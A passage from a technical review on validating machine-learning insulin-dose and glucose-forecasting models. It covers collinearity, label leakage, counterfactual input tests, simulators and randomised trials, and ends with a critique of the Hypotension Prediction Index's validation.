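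The effect probably depends on how mechanically the label follows from the inputs. A panel weighs many things and its members can disagree, and an enzyme level before surgery only partly determines the level afterwards. When the label is a fixed cut-off on a value the model receives, the model has nothing else to learn. Accepted boluses resemble the fixed cut-offs, whereas doses that a clinician chose by judgement are more like the panel's diagnoses.

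*Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026), a systematic review, could not quantify the effect consistently because few studies reported results for the same model with and without the overlapping inputs, a comparison that developers could easily provide.

### Label leakage in hospital records

Recent papers often call all of this "label leakage". *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) applies the term to autism screening models whose inputs include the questionnaire answers that produce the label. This would be an easy case for the two-step procedure, because a questionnaire score is already a sum.

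Other papers use the same term for information that becomes available only after the prediction is needed, which the procedure is not designed to find. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted deaths in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay, in records of 180,640 patients. Its three models had AUCs of about 0.97. The most influential codes included brain death and palliative care, and hospitals finalise such codes only after the patient has left or died. Of 92 published studies that predicted events within a stay from the same dataset or its predecessor, 37 used diagnosis codes from the stay as inputs, despite a warning in the documentation.

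Most patients who die in hospital never receive a code for brain death, so the code does not define death in hospital, and Step 1 would not find a near-perfect fit from it alone. The remedy is to check when each value became available, and Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored it. They warn that even a flag marking a condition as present on admission may be unsafe, because under US coding rules staff assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. *LeakBench* uses such a flag in data from 14 Chinese hospitals to decide which diagnoses a model may use. The flag shows that the patient had the condition on admission, but not that anyone had recorded it by then.

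The timing of a prediction also matters when the event is close. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment. The staff already know the outcome by then, and the model is only detecting the family's decision.

A GAM can also fail to reveal that a model looks up the label from a combination of inputs. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined 29,083 chest x-rays, each with 11 values from the patient's record. All x-rays of the same patient had the same 11 values and the same diagnoses, even when taken years apart. Only 152 combinations of values occurred in more than one patient, so a model could use the combination to identify the patient and copy the diagnoses from another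 x-ray. No single value identifies the patient, so a GAM that adds a separate curve for each value may show nothing unusual.

The solution for x-rays is to put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data, not both. Dose data need the same care when each bolus produces several examples. If Beauchamp and colleagues had split their examples at random instead of by date, most test doses could also have appeared in the training data.

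## Changing one input while holding the others fixed

The curves of an additive model summarise a dose model's behaviour across the recorded cases, but they become unreliable when inputs are correlated. Anyone who can run the dose model can get a more direct answer by changing the target glucose, keeping the patient's history and meal the same, and noting the new dose.

### Varying the target

The patient from the earlier examples is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, with glucose at 180 and 1 unit on board. These are the doses, in units, that different rules would give for three targets:

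| Rule | Target 90 | Target 140 | Target 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula with the new target | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Copy of the pump's fixed-target formula | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Best straight-line fit to data with a few random overrides | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Patient's true response, if one unit covers only 10 g | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The slope is the most useful result. As with the additive model's curve, the dose should fall by 1 unit for every 50 mg/dL that the target rises. A flat response suggests a copy. A dose that rises with the target is worse than a copy, and could come from data in which people took less insulin before exercise.

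The third row uses the earlier example of a model that makes only 24% of the correct change. The slope has the right direction but is far too shallow.

The first and last rows have the same slope, but the doses in the first are a unit too low at every target because it uses the wrong carbohydrate ratio, so checking the slope alone can miss some errors.

Beauchamp and colleagues could have run this test without retraining their networks. The networks take the target and the time allowed as separate numbers in the final layers, so both are easy to change for each held-out bolus. With ten networks per person, the researchers could also have measured how much the slope varies by chance. The new targets should stay close to levels that people reached after similar boluses. Few people go from 180 to 90 mg/dL within half an hour of starting a 60 g meal, so a network given that target and time would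 be extrapolating beyond most of its data.

### Why the right slope depends on the time allowed

The doses in the table assume that the insulin has finished acting, which takes several hours. At a shorter horizon, only part of the effect has occurred:

extra dose = desired extra fall in glucose / (sensitivity factor × share of the effect so far)

Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, approximate the insulin still active after t minutes as e^(−t/180) of the dose. With that curve and a sensitivity factor of 50, the figures are:

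| Time allowed | Share of the effect so far | Fall per unit (mg/dL) | Extra units to end 50 mg/dL lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15% | 8 | 6.5 |
| 60 minutes | 28% | 14 | 3.5 |
| 90 minutes | 39% | 20 | 2.5 |
| Until the insulin has finished acting | 100% | 50 | 1.0 |

The curve leaves out the delay before injected insulin reaches the blood, so the true figures for 30 minutes would be more extreme. The dose that meets the 30-minute target is also too dangerous to take, because the 6.5 extra units would lower glucose by about 325 mg/dL in total.

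Training on recorded doses has the opposite effect, because glucose measured soon after a dose is a weak guide to its size. Suppose people randomly override a fifth of doses by 1 unit, as before, and the noise at 60 minutes is only 25 mg/dL. The best straight-line rule then makes about 6% of the correct change, adding 0.2 units where 3.5 are needed. A nearly flat response at 60 minutes could therefore come from a model that has copied the dosing formula or from one that has learned all it can from the data. The researcher should work out the expected slope for each horizon before running the test.

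### A copy that passes the test

Some users change the calculator's target themselves, for example by raising it before exercise. If the developer gives the model that setting as its target, the model can copy the whole formula, including the target. It will then return exactly 5.8, 4.8 and 3.8 units.

Other changes can expose this copy, because the standard formula has no term for them:

| Change, with everything else fixed | Copy of the variable-target formula | Model of the patient's response |
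|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes allowed instead of 60 | Same dose | Different dose |
| Glucose at 180 and falling, instead of steady | Same dose | Lower dose |
| Exercise in the past few hours | Same dose | Lower dose |

The researcher changes the trend by editing the recent sensor readings so that they still end at 180 but start, for instance, at 210 15 minutes earlier. The exercise test works only if the model receives some measure of activity, and Beauchamp and colleagues' networks received none.

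Passing the last two tests is weaker evidence than passing the first. Some calculators already adjust for the trend, and many people habitually cut their doses after exercise, so a model could have copied either. A sensible response to the time allowed is harder to copy because calculators don't compute a dose to reach a given level in exactly 60 or 90 minutes.

### Permutation, partial dependence and SHAP

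Three common methods also estimate how a model uses an input, but all of them can mislead when inputs are collinear.

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after the researcher shuffles one input among the test cases. If shuffling the target glucose does not raise a dose model's error, the model makes little use of it. The method does not show whether increasing an input raises or lowers the prediction. It also creates cases that never occur, such as a dinner with 90 g of carbohydrate paired with the 2-unit bolus from a snack. When two inputs carry the same information, shuffling one may barely raise the error because the model can still use the other.

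A partial-dependence curve shows whether a model's average output rises or falls as one input changes. To draw it, the researcher sets that input to the same value in every test case, averages the outputs, and repeats this for a range of values. For the target, this is the test above averaged over many boluses. The average can hide a model that responds correctly for some people and backwards for others, so it is better to plot a line for each case. Setting insulin to 8 units in every case also applies that dose to snacks for which nobody would take it.

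SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a single prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. It starts with a set of known inputs, adds one more, and records how much the expected prediction changes. The Shapley value of an input is a weighted average of these changes over all sets of the other inputs. For a linear model with independent inputs, it is the input's coefficient times the input's difference from its average. If each unit lowers the forecast by 50 mg/dL and the average bolus is 4.5 units, a 6-unit bolus has a Shapley value of −75 mg/dL.

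SHAP has to assume something about the inputs that are not yet known. Suppose a model forecasts glucose by adding 4 mg/dL for each gram of carbohydrate and ignores insulin. The average meal is 40 g, and this one is 60 g with a 5-unit bolus, so the forecast is 80 mg/dL above average. If everyone takes 1 unit per 12 g, the size of the meal can be calculated from the bolus alone. A version of SHAP that uses this relationship divides the 80 mg/dL equally between carbohydrate and insulin, so insulin seems to raise glucose by 40 mg/dL even though the model ignores it. Another version draws the missing carbohydrate value at random from other meals. It correctly gives insulin zero here, but it would have to evaluate a real network on unrealistic pairs of meals and doses.

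A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, also advises caution with such explanations, because an input's importance can depend on its timing and its correlation with other inputs.

### Two networks trained on one patient

Prendin and colleagues used SHAP to compare the two forecasters described earlier, which were almost equally accurate. They trained both on the first six weeks of data from subject 588 and tested them on the last ten days. They chose her because she had recorded her meals and insulin most completely.

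The network without the extra layer received insulin and carbohydrate as recorded. In the other, the layer applied fixed absorption curves, which estimate how much of each is still active and are also a possible remedy for the problem. The results were:

| | Raw inputs | Absorption curves |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 minutes (mg/dL) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| RMSE at 60 minutes (mg/dL) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
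| Effect of insulin on the forecast, according to SHAP | Mostly raises it | Mostly lowers it |
| Median time in range, using 30-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 80.7% |
| Median time in range, using 60-minute forecasts | 60.9% | 79.2% |
| Median correction insulin, 30-minute forecasts (units) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Median correction insulin, 60-minute forecasts (units) | 0 | 2.4 |

Recent glucose mattered most in both networks. With raw inputs, carbohydrate at 30 minutes also had mixed effects, sometimes raising the forecast and sometimes lowering it. Prendin and colleagues attribute these errors to collinearity between meals and boluses. SHAP as they define it can assign a meal's effect to insulin, so part of the reversal might come from the method.

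They also tested whether the networks could guide treatment. For each of five eight-hour periods after a meal, they fitted a physiological model to the patient's data and used it to simulate what other doses would have done. From two hours after the meal, if glucose was above 180, software tried a range of correction doses in the network and chose the one with the lowest value of

(forecast − 120)² + 10 × dose²

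This search is itself a test of changing one input, because it varies only the dose. If the forecast is above 120 and rises with insulin, any dose increases both terms, so the software chooses zero, as it did throughout with the raw-input network. But the software would also have chosen zero if the network had ignored insulin, because of the penalty on the dose. The replays therefore confirm that this network was useless for choosing corrections, but they don't show whether its forecasts rose with insulin.

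A reversed effect could do more harm in a system that also acted at lower glucose. Suppose a network forecasts a glucose of 90 mg/dL without insulin and adds 5 mg/dL for each unit. The same expression would favour about 4 units for someone who needs none.

The other network's 30-minute version suggested nearly twice as much insulin as its 60-minute version, as one would expect when the dose must bring glucose to 120 in half the time.

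The improvement from 60.9% to 80.7% was simulated over five post-meal periods from one patient, excluding periods in which she ate again or took a correction. The physiological model used in the simulation assumes that insulin lowers glucose, so almost any moderate correction at high glucose would have raised time in range. The result supports the direction of the second network's response but is much weaker evidence that the doses were the right size. Some of the difference could also come from random initialization, since there was only one network of each kind at each horizon.

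Prendin and colleagues also warn that SHAP describes how inputs relate to a model's prediction and can't establish what causes glucose to change. If a patient often exercises around meals, for example, carbohydrate might get a low or negative SHAP value because the exercise lowers glucose. Stress, alcohol, illness and the menstrual cycle can make SHAP values misleading in similar ways. The researchers conclude that SHAP can reveal a bias only when combined with knowledge of physiology.

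### Larger tests of forecasters

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 directly changed the insulin or carbohydrate inputs to models that predict or generate glucose. None did this with a dose model.

Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to a larger replication of Prendin and colleagues' study. They trained separate networks for all 12 people in OhioT1DM and 13 in Manchester, and repeated the training from five random starts. They then added 2 to 15 units to the insulin on board and recorded the predicted glucose change over two hours. The version with the lowest one-step error predicted that the added insulin would raise glucose in 3 of the 12 Ohio participants and 3 of the 13 in Manchester. A version trained with some glucose readings hidden got the direction wrong for more people, 5 in Ohio and 6 in Manchester. A third version, which also had a penalty for responses in the wrong direction,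 got it wrong for none in Ohio and one in Manchester.

These results qualify the earlier finding about absorption curves. All three versions received estimates of active insulin and carbohydrate, yet two often predicted the wrong direction. These estimates were enough for subject 588, but they don't guarantee correct predictions for other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the direction of the slopes and warn against reading them as realistic effects. A rough comparison supports their caution. The Manchester participants' sensitivity factors averaged 32 mg/dL per unit, and by the study's decay curve about half of that fall, or about 16 mg/dL per unit, should appear within two hours. The version with the penalty predicted an average fall of 5.2 mg/dL per unit, and the most accurate version predicted 2.0.

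Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, ran a similar test on 25 people who used automated insulin delivery. They added a 2-unit correction bolus when glucose was at least 180 and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. The errors below are average absolute errors at 30 minutes, with basal insulin records included:

| Forecaster | Error (mg/dL) | Forecasts that fell or stayed the same |
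|---|---|---|
| GRU, a recurrent network | 15.8 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.0 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.2 | 71% |
| PMB-NN, trained to agree with a physiological equation | 16.2 | 85% |
| LSTM, another recurrent network | 17.5 | 1% |

The most accurate model in this comparison got the direction wrong in 89% of cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this results from how automated systems respond to high glucose, as in the simulated data described earlier. Nearly all the forecasts correctly rose when the researchers added carbohydrate at low glucose. The models may have been able to learn this effect because people often treat low glucose with food and no insulin.

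An unchanged forecast counts as a pass in this test, so a model that ignores insulin would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the response. The 2-unit bolus lowered PMB-NN's median forecast at 60 minutes by only 3.9 mg/dL. When they added 2 units to the insulin on board without entering a bolus, the forecast fell by 0.4 mg/dL. The same amount of insulin can have very different effects on the forecast depending on which input the researcher changes. A realistic test has to update every input that depends on the dose.

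*Interventional Flow Matching* (2026) scores the direction and size of the change in forecast glucose separately, after adding 2 units of insulin or 50 g of carbohydrate. It leaves out insulin tests when glucose is near the bottom of the allowed range, where the forecast has no room to fall. It also reuses the same random numbers for each pair of forecasts, so any difference comes from the changed input. Pellizzari, Prendin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Physiological Plausibility of GAN-Generated Blood Glucose in Type 1 Diabetes*, instead used rank correlation, which measures how consistently glucose falls as insulin rises. That score could be perfect even if the falls were far too small.

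Cai and colleagues found similar results in hospital data when they tested a flexible statistical model on 40 inpatients with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. Without constraints, the model's predictions were physiologically sound in only 67.8% of cases for type 1 and 59.4% for type 2. Constraining the direction of each effect raised both figures to nearly 100%, which is expected because the constraints impose the property being measured. In their examples, the unconstrained model tended to change the insulin dose in the wrong direction.

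Real records can't show how large the response should have been, because nobody observes the same meal with two different doses. Namazi and Shakeri therefore simulated pairs of episodes that share the patient, the history and the later meals and differ only in insulin. The difference in simulated glucose within each pair is the correct response at 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes, so a forecaster can fail for predicting a response that is too weak or too early, as well as one in the wrong direction.

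## Testing doses the formula would not have given

Changing the dose in a model's input shows what the model predicts for a dose nobody took, but not whether the prediction is right. Suppose every 60 g meal in a patient's record came with about 5 units of insulin. One forecaster predicts that 8 units would lower glucose by a further 150 mg/dL, and another predicts no further change. Both can have the same error on held-out records, because the formula chose those doses too. Their predictions differ only for combinations of meal and dose that never occurred, so the test has to include some of these.

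A test dose need not be unusual in size. Ibrahim and colleagues added up to 15 units to the insulin on board in their tests, and about 1 in 20 recorded boluses in their data was at least that large. But such records lack large doses given when the formula would have recommended small ones.

The records contain no outcomes for doses that nobody took in a given situation. Predictions for those doses have to be checked against outcomes from a simulator, from occasions when people departed from the formula, or from a trial.

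### Two forecasters choosing boluses

Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, tested the same two forecasters in the usual way and with unfamiliar doses. They used an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, a physiological model of type 1 diabetes, to generate 100 days of data for each of ten virtual adults. They set the boluses by the standard formula without insulin on board, and corrected towards 140 mg/dL only when glucose was above 150. To imitate carbohydrate-counting errors, they multiplied the carbohydrate in the formula by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. They also gave each bolus at a random time within 15 minutes of the meal.

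One forecaster was an LSTM network, trained separately for each virtual adult on 70 of the 100 days. The other came from Loop, an open-source automated insulin system that people set up themselves. Its forecaster calculates the effects of insulin and carbohydrate separately, using rules based on known physiology instead of learning from a training set.

Lee and colleagues first measured both forecasters' errors on 15 held-out days of formula-dosed data. Then they let each forecaster choose the boluses for 100 days per virtual adult. After every meal, software drew 50 doses at random, from zero up to the dose for a meal containing 40% of the day's carbohydrate. The forecaster predicted glucose over the next four hours for each dose, and the software gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk, using a score that penalises both low and high glucose. Because the simulator can show what follows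 any dose, the researchers could also measure the forecasters' errors for doses the software considered but did not give.

| | LSTM network | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 minutes, formula-dosed data (mg/dL) | 11.57 | 18.46 |
| RMSE at 30 minutes, candidate doses | 20.69 | 23.98 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, candidate doses | 54.06 | 49.91 |
| – meal and dose within the training combinations | 22.73 | 48.69 |
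| – meal and dose outside them | 62.83 | 50.40 |
| Median time in range, 70–180 mg/dL | 77.14% | 86.20% |
| Median time below 70 | 4.34% | 2.56% |
| Median time above 180 | 17.42% | 10.07% |

The network was more accurate than Loop on the usual test, and its lead grew with the forecast horizon. It was also far more accurate for candidate doses that resembled its training data. But the squared errors in the table imply that about 70% of the candidates did not resemble that data. For those, the network's typical error nearly tripled, while Loop's hardly changed. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, from August 2026, similarly warns that in insulin control, small biases can look acceptable under past dosing and become unsafe when the dosing policy changes.

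Searching through many doses makes such errors more harmful. If the forecasts for unfamiliar doses are often wrong by 60 mg/dL, some of the 50 candidate doses will look good only because of the error, and the software picks whichever dose looks best.

Loop chose better doses despite errors of about 50 mg/dL because its forecasts changed in the right direction as the dose changed. If a patient's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, a forecast that is 50 mg/dL too high at every dose leads to about one unit too many. A forecast that rises with insulin can lead to no insulin being given when glucose is high. Lee and colleagues tested for this error by giving each forecaster an average bolus without a meal, and an average meal without a bolus. Loop's predictions were close to the simulator's, but the network tended to predict that glucose would rise after insulin, and it underestimated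 the rise after food.

### What the study shows about collinearity

Lee and colleagues hypothesize that the network could not learn the separate effects of insulin and carbohydrate because the formula ties the two so closely together. Their results fit this explanation well, but two details of their data complicate it.

Random error in the carbohydrate estimates changes a 5-unit dose by up to 1 unit, a variance of about 0.33 units², and 70 days contain about 200 meals. If the network received the true carbohydrate amounts, these changes were a small randomised experiment. By the standard-error formula given earlier, insulin's effect could then have been estimated to within about 5 mg/dL per unit, even with noise of 40 mg/dL. The data would have been good enough, and the fault would lie with the network or its training. If the network received the same mistaken estimates that the formula used,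 the dose still followed from the network's carbohydrate input, and the errors gave it no information about insulin's effect. Training the same network on doses chosen independently of the meal would show how much of the failure comes from collinearity.

About half the boluses came shortly before the meal, when the network's input would have included insulin but no food yet. A meal followed within 15 minutes, so predicting a rise in glucose was often correct, but the same prediction is wrong when someone takes insulin and doesn't eat. *Interventional Flow Matching* describes this as the difference between doses that follow from a person's habits and doses that a plan imposes.

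The comparison between the forecasters is also narrow, covering one type of network, ten virtual adults and one method of choosing doses, used only at meals. Lee and colleagues expect the same problem with any method that compares forecasts several hours ahead, but they did not test others. A search limited to doses near the formula's would probably have done less harm, since the network was accurate there. Loop's forecasts depend on settings that the user enters, and a virtual patient's settings are probably more accurate than a real person's. The researchers report no time in range for the formula itself, so the result doesn't show whether either forecaster improved on it. They also don't claim that rule-based forecasters are better in general, and they expect machine learning to do better eventually if the models learn the separate effects.

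Lee and colleagues found a similarly high correlation between insulin and carbohydrate in the real-world dataset OhioT1DM, and they expect models trained on it to fail in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues' later tests on that dataset only partly support this, because their most accurate network got the direction of insulin's effect wrong for 3 of the 12 people.

The reversal that Namazi and Shakeri found came from simulated records of an automated insulin system. In the ordinary records, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher. When the researchers changed the basal insulin themselves, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Lee and colleagues thought the problem might be milder in data from automated systems, where insulin depends less on carbohydrate. However, that weaker dependence does not prevent the problem if the system gives insulin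 in response to rising glucose.

### Simulators and their errors

Tests like these are still uncommon. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, a 2026 review, covers digital twins, models fitted to an individual to try out changes on the model first. It counted 21 studies that used accuracy measures or statistical tests, 9 that used simulation and 4 that ran clinical trials, with some studies in more than one group. *MetaboNet-Bench*, the 2026 forecasting benchmark, warns that its design does not cover safety in deployment.

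A simulator provides the correct response to every dose, so researchers can use it to score a model's choice of dose as well as its forecast. In Namazi and Shakeri's bolus test, the largest option added three times the patient's average bolus. ARIMAX, a linear model, was best at predicting the direction of the effect, but it picked the best option in only 6% of episodes. The most successful forecaster did so in 31%. Using the same option every time, selected with hindsight, would have been the best choice in 47.5%.

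*Interventional Flow Matching* argues that models cannot exactly forecast the effects of planned doses, because activity, stress, illness and recording errors also affect glucose. It proposes judging models on the direction and size of their predicted responses and on how consistently they rank doses. For dosing, the size matters as much as the ranking. If glucose needs to fall by 50 mg/dL and one unit is enough, a model that predicts a fall of only 20 mg/dL per unit ranks every dose correctly but recommends 2.5 units instead of one.

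The scoring can also be flawed. Namazi and Shakeri counted risk only for the four hours after the change. They warn that this may favour large doses, since insulin still active after that can cause a low that the score misses. Lee and colleagues avoided this by measuring time in range over whole days.

Simulated patients are simpler than real ones. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator in place of preclinical trials for automated insulin algorithms, but that doesn't mean it models a particular person accurately. A forecaster that gets the direction of insulin's effect wrong in the simulator has a serious fault, because the direction doesn't depend on the simulator's exact parameters. Getting the size of the effect right in the simulator is weaker evidence that the forecaster will do so for real patients, especially if its equations are similar to the simulator's.

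### Replaying a patient's own record

Retrospective replay fits a physiological model to a patient's own records to bring the simulation closer to that patient. Prendin and colleagues used a tool called ReplayBG to simulate the correction doses described earlier. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, from 2023, uses a different model to replay one participant's day with the lunchtime bolus, or the lunch itself, at 50% and 150% of its original size. Glucose moved in the expected direction each time, and the differences had almost disappeared after dinner.

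However, the fitted physiological model learns from the same formula-set doses as the model under test. Suppose a 60 g meal with 5 units of insulin leaves glucose where it started. The meal may have raised glucose by 250 mg/dL and each unit lowered it by 50, or the meal may have raised it by 150 and each unit lowered it by 30. Replaying the meal with 7 units would lower glucose by 100 mg/dL in the first case and by 60 in the second. The timing of the glucose changes and the limits built into the physiological model narrow the range, but the predicted drop still depends partly on the researchers' assumptions.

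A close fit to the original day also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions under other conditions. *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) compared three ways of estimating a patient's parameters. One of them, ReplayBG, reproduced the observed day better than simulation-based inference, which uses many simulated examples to learn which parameters are likely to have produced a glucose trace. But when the researchers continued to the next day or altered the meals, simulation-based inference had the lowest errors of the three.

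A tester should check the replay model on later days with different doses before using it to judge anything else. Repeating the replay with many plausible sets of parameters also helps. If a recommended dose causes low glucose in nearly all of these replays, that is good evidence against the dose. If the results vary widely, the record isn't enough to tell whether the dose would cause low glucose.

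### Missed and late boluses

When patients depart from the formula in ordinary life, forecasts can be checked against what actually happened. A forgotten bolus shows how food affects glucose without mealtime insulin. For a patient with a carbohydrate ratio of 12 and a sensitivity factor of 50, a 60 g meal would eventually raise glucose by 250 mg/dL. A forecaster that has learned only the combined effect of meals and boluses will predict far too small a rise. The tester can detect this by averaging the signed errors after such meals and comparing the result with the average for ordinary meals. A bolus taken 45 minutes late is also useful because it provides a period with food alone, followed by one with both food and insulin.

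The reason for a missed bolus affects how useful it is as a test. A participant in *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* took no bolus for a meal and then exercised for 41 minutes, and had probably skipped it on purpose. The exercise would make the meal's effect look smaller. Some apparent lapses are recording errors, such as an unlogged injection or a logged meal that was never eaten. The best test cases are boluses that people reported forgetting, with no exercise or illness around the same time. These cases can reveal that a forecaster underestimates the effect of food, but there may be only a few per person.

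### Changes in pump settings

When a clinician changes a setting, the formula starts to produce new combinations of meal and dose, which are especially useful for testing a dose model. For example, the earlier patient's calculator used a ratio of 12 instead of 10, so 5.4 units for a 60 g meal left glucose at 160. After the clinician corrected the ratio, the same meal got 6.4 units and glucose settled at 110.

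The tester trains the dose model only on records from before the change. The model then receives the later meals, with the glucose the patient actually reached as the target:

| | Before the change (result 160) | After the change (result 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded dose | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Copy of the old formula | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Model that makes 24% of the correct change, as in the earlier example | 5.4 | 5.6 |
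| Model of the patient's true response | 5.4 | 6.4 |

Individual results will be noisy, so the tester should average them. With noise of 40 mg/dL, the average over 50 meals is uncertain by about 6 mg/dL, or 0.1 units for the model of the true response.

A model that receives recent meals and boluses can pass this test by inferring the new ratio from them and copying the new formula. It can't do this at the first meal after the change, because the recent meals and boluses still reflect the old ratio. But each change provides only one such meal, so the tester would have to pool changes from many people.

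Clinicians also change settings for reasons that may affect the result. If the patient had become less sensitive to insulin, the larger dose might only restore the old glucose levels, and even a model that had correctly learned the earlier response would give the wrong dose. Comparing a few weeks on either side of the change reduces this problem but does not rule it out. A switch to another brand of pump is a better test if it has nothing to do with the patient's condition. Under the formulas Buchanan and colleagues worked out for the two pumps, moving from the Omnipod to the MiniMed would raise the dose for a 60 g meal at a glucose of 110 from 4 units to 5 if the unit of insulin on board came from a correction.

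### Randomised changes

After the calculator recommends a dose, software could randomly choose between the full dose and one unit less, and log its choice. This creates as much variation as the random half-unit changes suggested earlier, and the dose never exceeds the recommendation, but glucose ends up about 50 mg/dL higher after the half of meals that get the smaller dose. The safety limits could rule out reductions for small boluses, during illness or when glucose is already high.

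With noise of 40 mg/dL, about 20 boluses would usually be enough to show that insulin lowers this patient's glucose, because the expected difference of 50 mg/dL would be 2.8 times its standard error. Telling a sensitivity of 50 from one of 40 would take about 256 boluses. The tester compares the observed difference between the two groups of meals with the difference the forecaster predicted. Each meal has to stay in the group the software assigned, even if the patient took a different dose, because the patient's reason for changing the dose may also affect glucose.

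Such a trial measures the effect of one unit near the usual dose. It provides no direct evidence about doses far from the formula's, where Lee and colleagues' network failed, so testing those doses still requires a simulator.

Existing trials have randomised broader treatments than individual doses. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* randomly assigned people to have an app's algorithm adjust their insulin settings every week for 12 weeks or to keep their prescribed settings. The weekly adjustments themselves were not random, so the trial can show whether the adaptive app helps people, but not what one more unit of insulin would do to a given person's glucose.

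*From narratives to numbers and back* (2026) describes a trial in which people with automated insulin delivery tried out new basal and bolus settings on their own digital twins. Their time in range increased significantly after they made adjustments. Ibrahim and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial, and report that it was randomised and lasted six months. The improvement is evidence that the programme as a whole was useful, though reviewing the settings every two weeks could account for some of the benefit. It doesn't show that the twins correctly predicted the effect of each change. Researchers could test that by comparing the glucose each twin predicted for the new settings with the person's actual glucose after adopting them.

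## The same problem in blood-pressure alarms, driving and retail prices

Researchers have run few of these tests on dose models but have run close equivalents in other fields. Models for a commercial blood-pressure alarm, self-driving cars and retail sales forecasts have scored well while relying on something simpler than their developers intended. Some of these cases resemble insulin dosing more closely than others.

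### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Blood pressure often falls during surgery, and patients whose pressure falls too low have more kidney and heart damage afterwards. Anaesthetists usually try to keep the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, at 65 mmHg or above. Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index is supposed to warn them before hypotension occurs, defined as a mean pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. It analyses the arterial waveform, the curve of the pressure during each beat, and shows a number from 0 to 100. By default, an alarm sounds at about 85.

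The developers screened 3,022 features of the waveform and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. In their own validation, published in 2018, the index had an AUC of 0.95 five minutes before the event.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that how the developers chose their examples could explain much of this score. For examples of hypotension, the developers took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the event, whatever the pressure was then. For examples without hypotension, they took the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75. A reading below 75 could therefore enter the data only if hypotension followed.

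In a later dataset, only 18% of readings of 72 in patients with an arterial catheter were followed by a pressure below 65 within 15 minutes. Out of 100 such readings, the developers' method could include some of the 18 that came before hypotension but none of the other 82. A model trained on the remaining examples would learn that hypotension always follows a reading of 72, and a test set chosen in the same way would not reveal the error.

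Enevoldsen and Vistisen had become suspicious because of the odd shape of the published results. At one alarm threshold, the index seemed to detect more than 60% of events with almost no false alarms. They simulated pressure readings, removed those below 75 from the examples without hypotension, and got the same shape and a much higher AUC. They could not check what the algorithm had learned because it is proprietary, and they presented their explanation as a hypothesis.

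They also objected to the baseline. The developers had compared the index with the recent change in pressure, which is a poor predictor, rather than with the current pressure. Only one of eight later validation studies compared the index with the current pressure. That study, published by Davies, Vistisen and colleagues in 2020, covered 255 patients and reported an AUC of 0.926 for the index and 0.807 for the current pressure. Edwards Lifesciences cites it on its product page. But only the index's results had the odd shape, and the description of the methods does not explain why. Another of the eight studies avoided the selection problem by taking readings before both kinds of event. It found an AUC of 0.768, though from only 77 cases of hypotension.

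In a published debate about the index, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024, *CON*) discuss an erratum that retracted the primary conclusion of a validation study, and argue that the index needs new validation or complete redevelopment. Longrois and de Tymowski (2024, *PRO*) defend the index on physiological grounds.

### What the index adds to a pressure threshold

*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension* (Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, 2024) prospectively compared the index with current blood pressure in 100 surgical patients. An alarm set to sound below 73 mmHg agreed with the index's default alarm 97% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because both alarms are silent for long periods. Two unrelated alarms that each sounded 10% of the time would still agree 82% of the time. The AUCs for predicting hypotension within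 five minutes are more convincing, at 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for current pressure.

Defenders of the index replied with a much larger analysis, *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies. Five of the 14 authors worked for Edwards, and most of the others had received fees or research funding from it. They repeated the original selection, then ran a second analysis including readings between 65 and 75 whether or not hypotension followed. In patients with an arterial catheter, the index's AUC at five minutes was 0.957 with the original selection and 0.923 without it. They concluded that the index remained an excellent predictor. In the same analysis, however, the current pressure alone had an AUC of 0.932.

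Davies and colleagues argued that the index is not a copy of the pressure. None of its 23 features is the mean pressure, and at a pressure of 75 the index ranged from 7 to 98. They said the pressure scored highly because a measurement taken over time tends to predict its own future values. Heart rate, for example, predicted a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with an AUC of 0.973. They also warned that treating everyone with a pressure of 72 would mean treating the 82% who were not about to become hypotensive.

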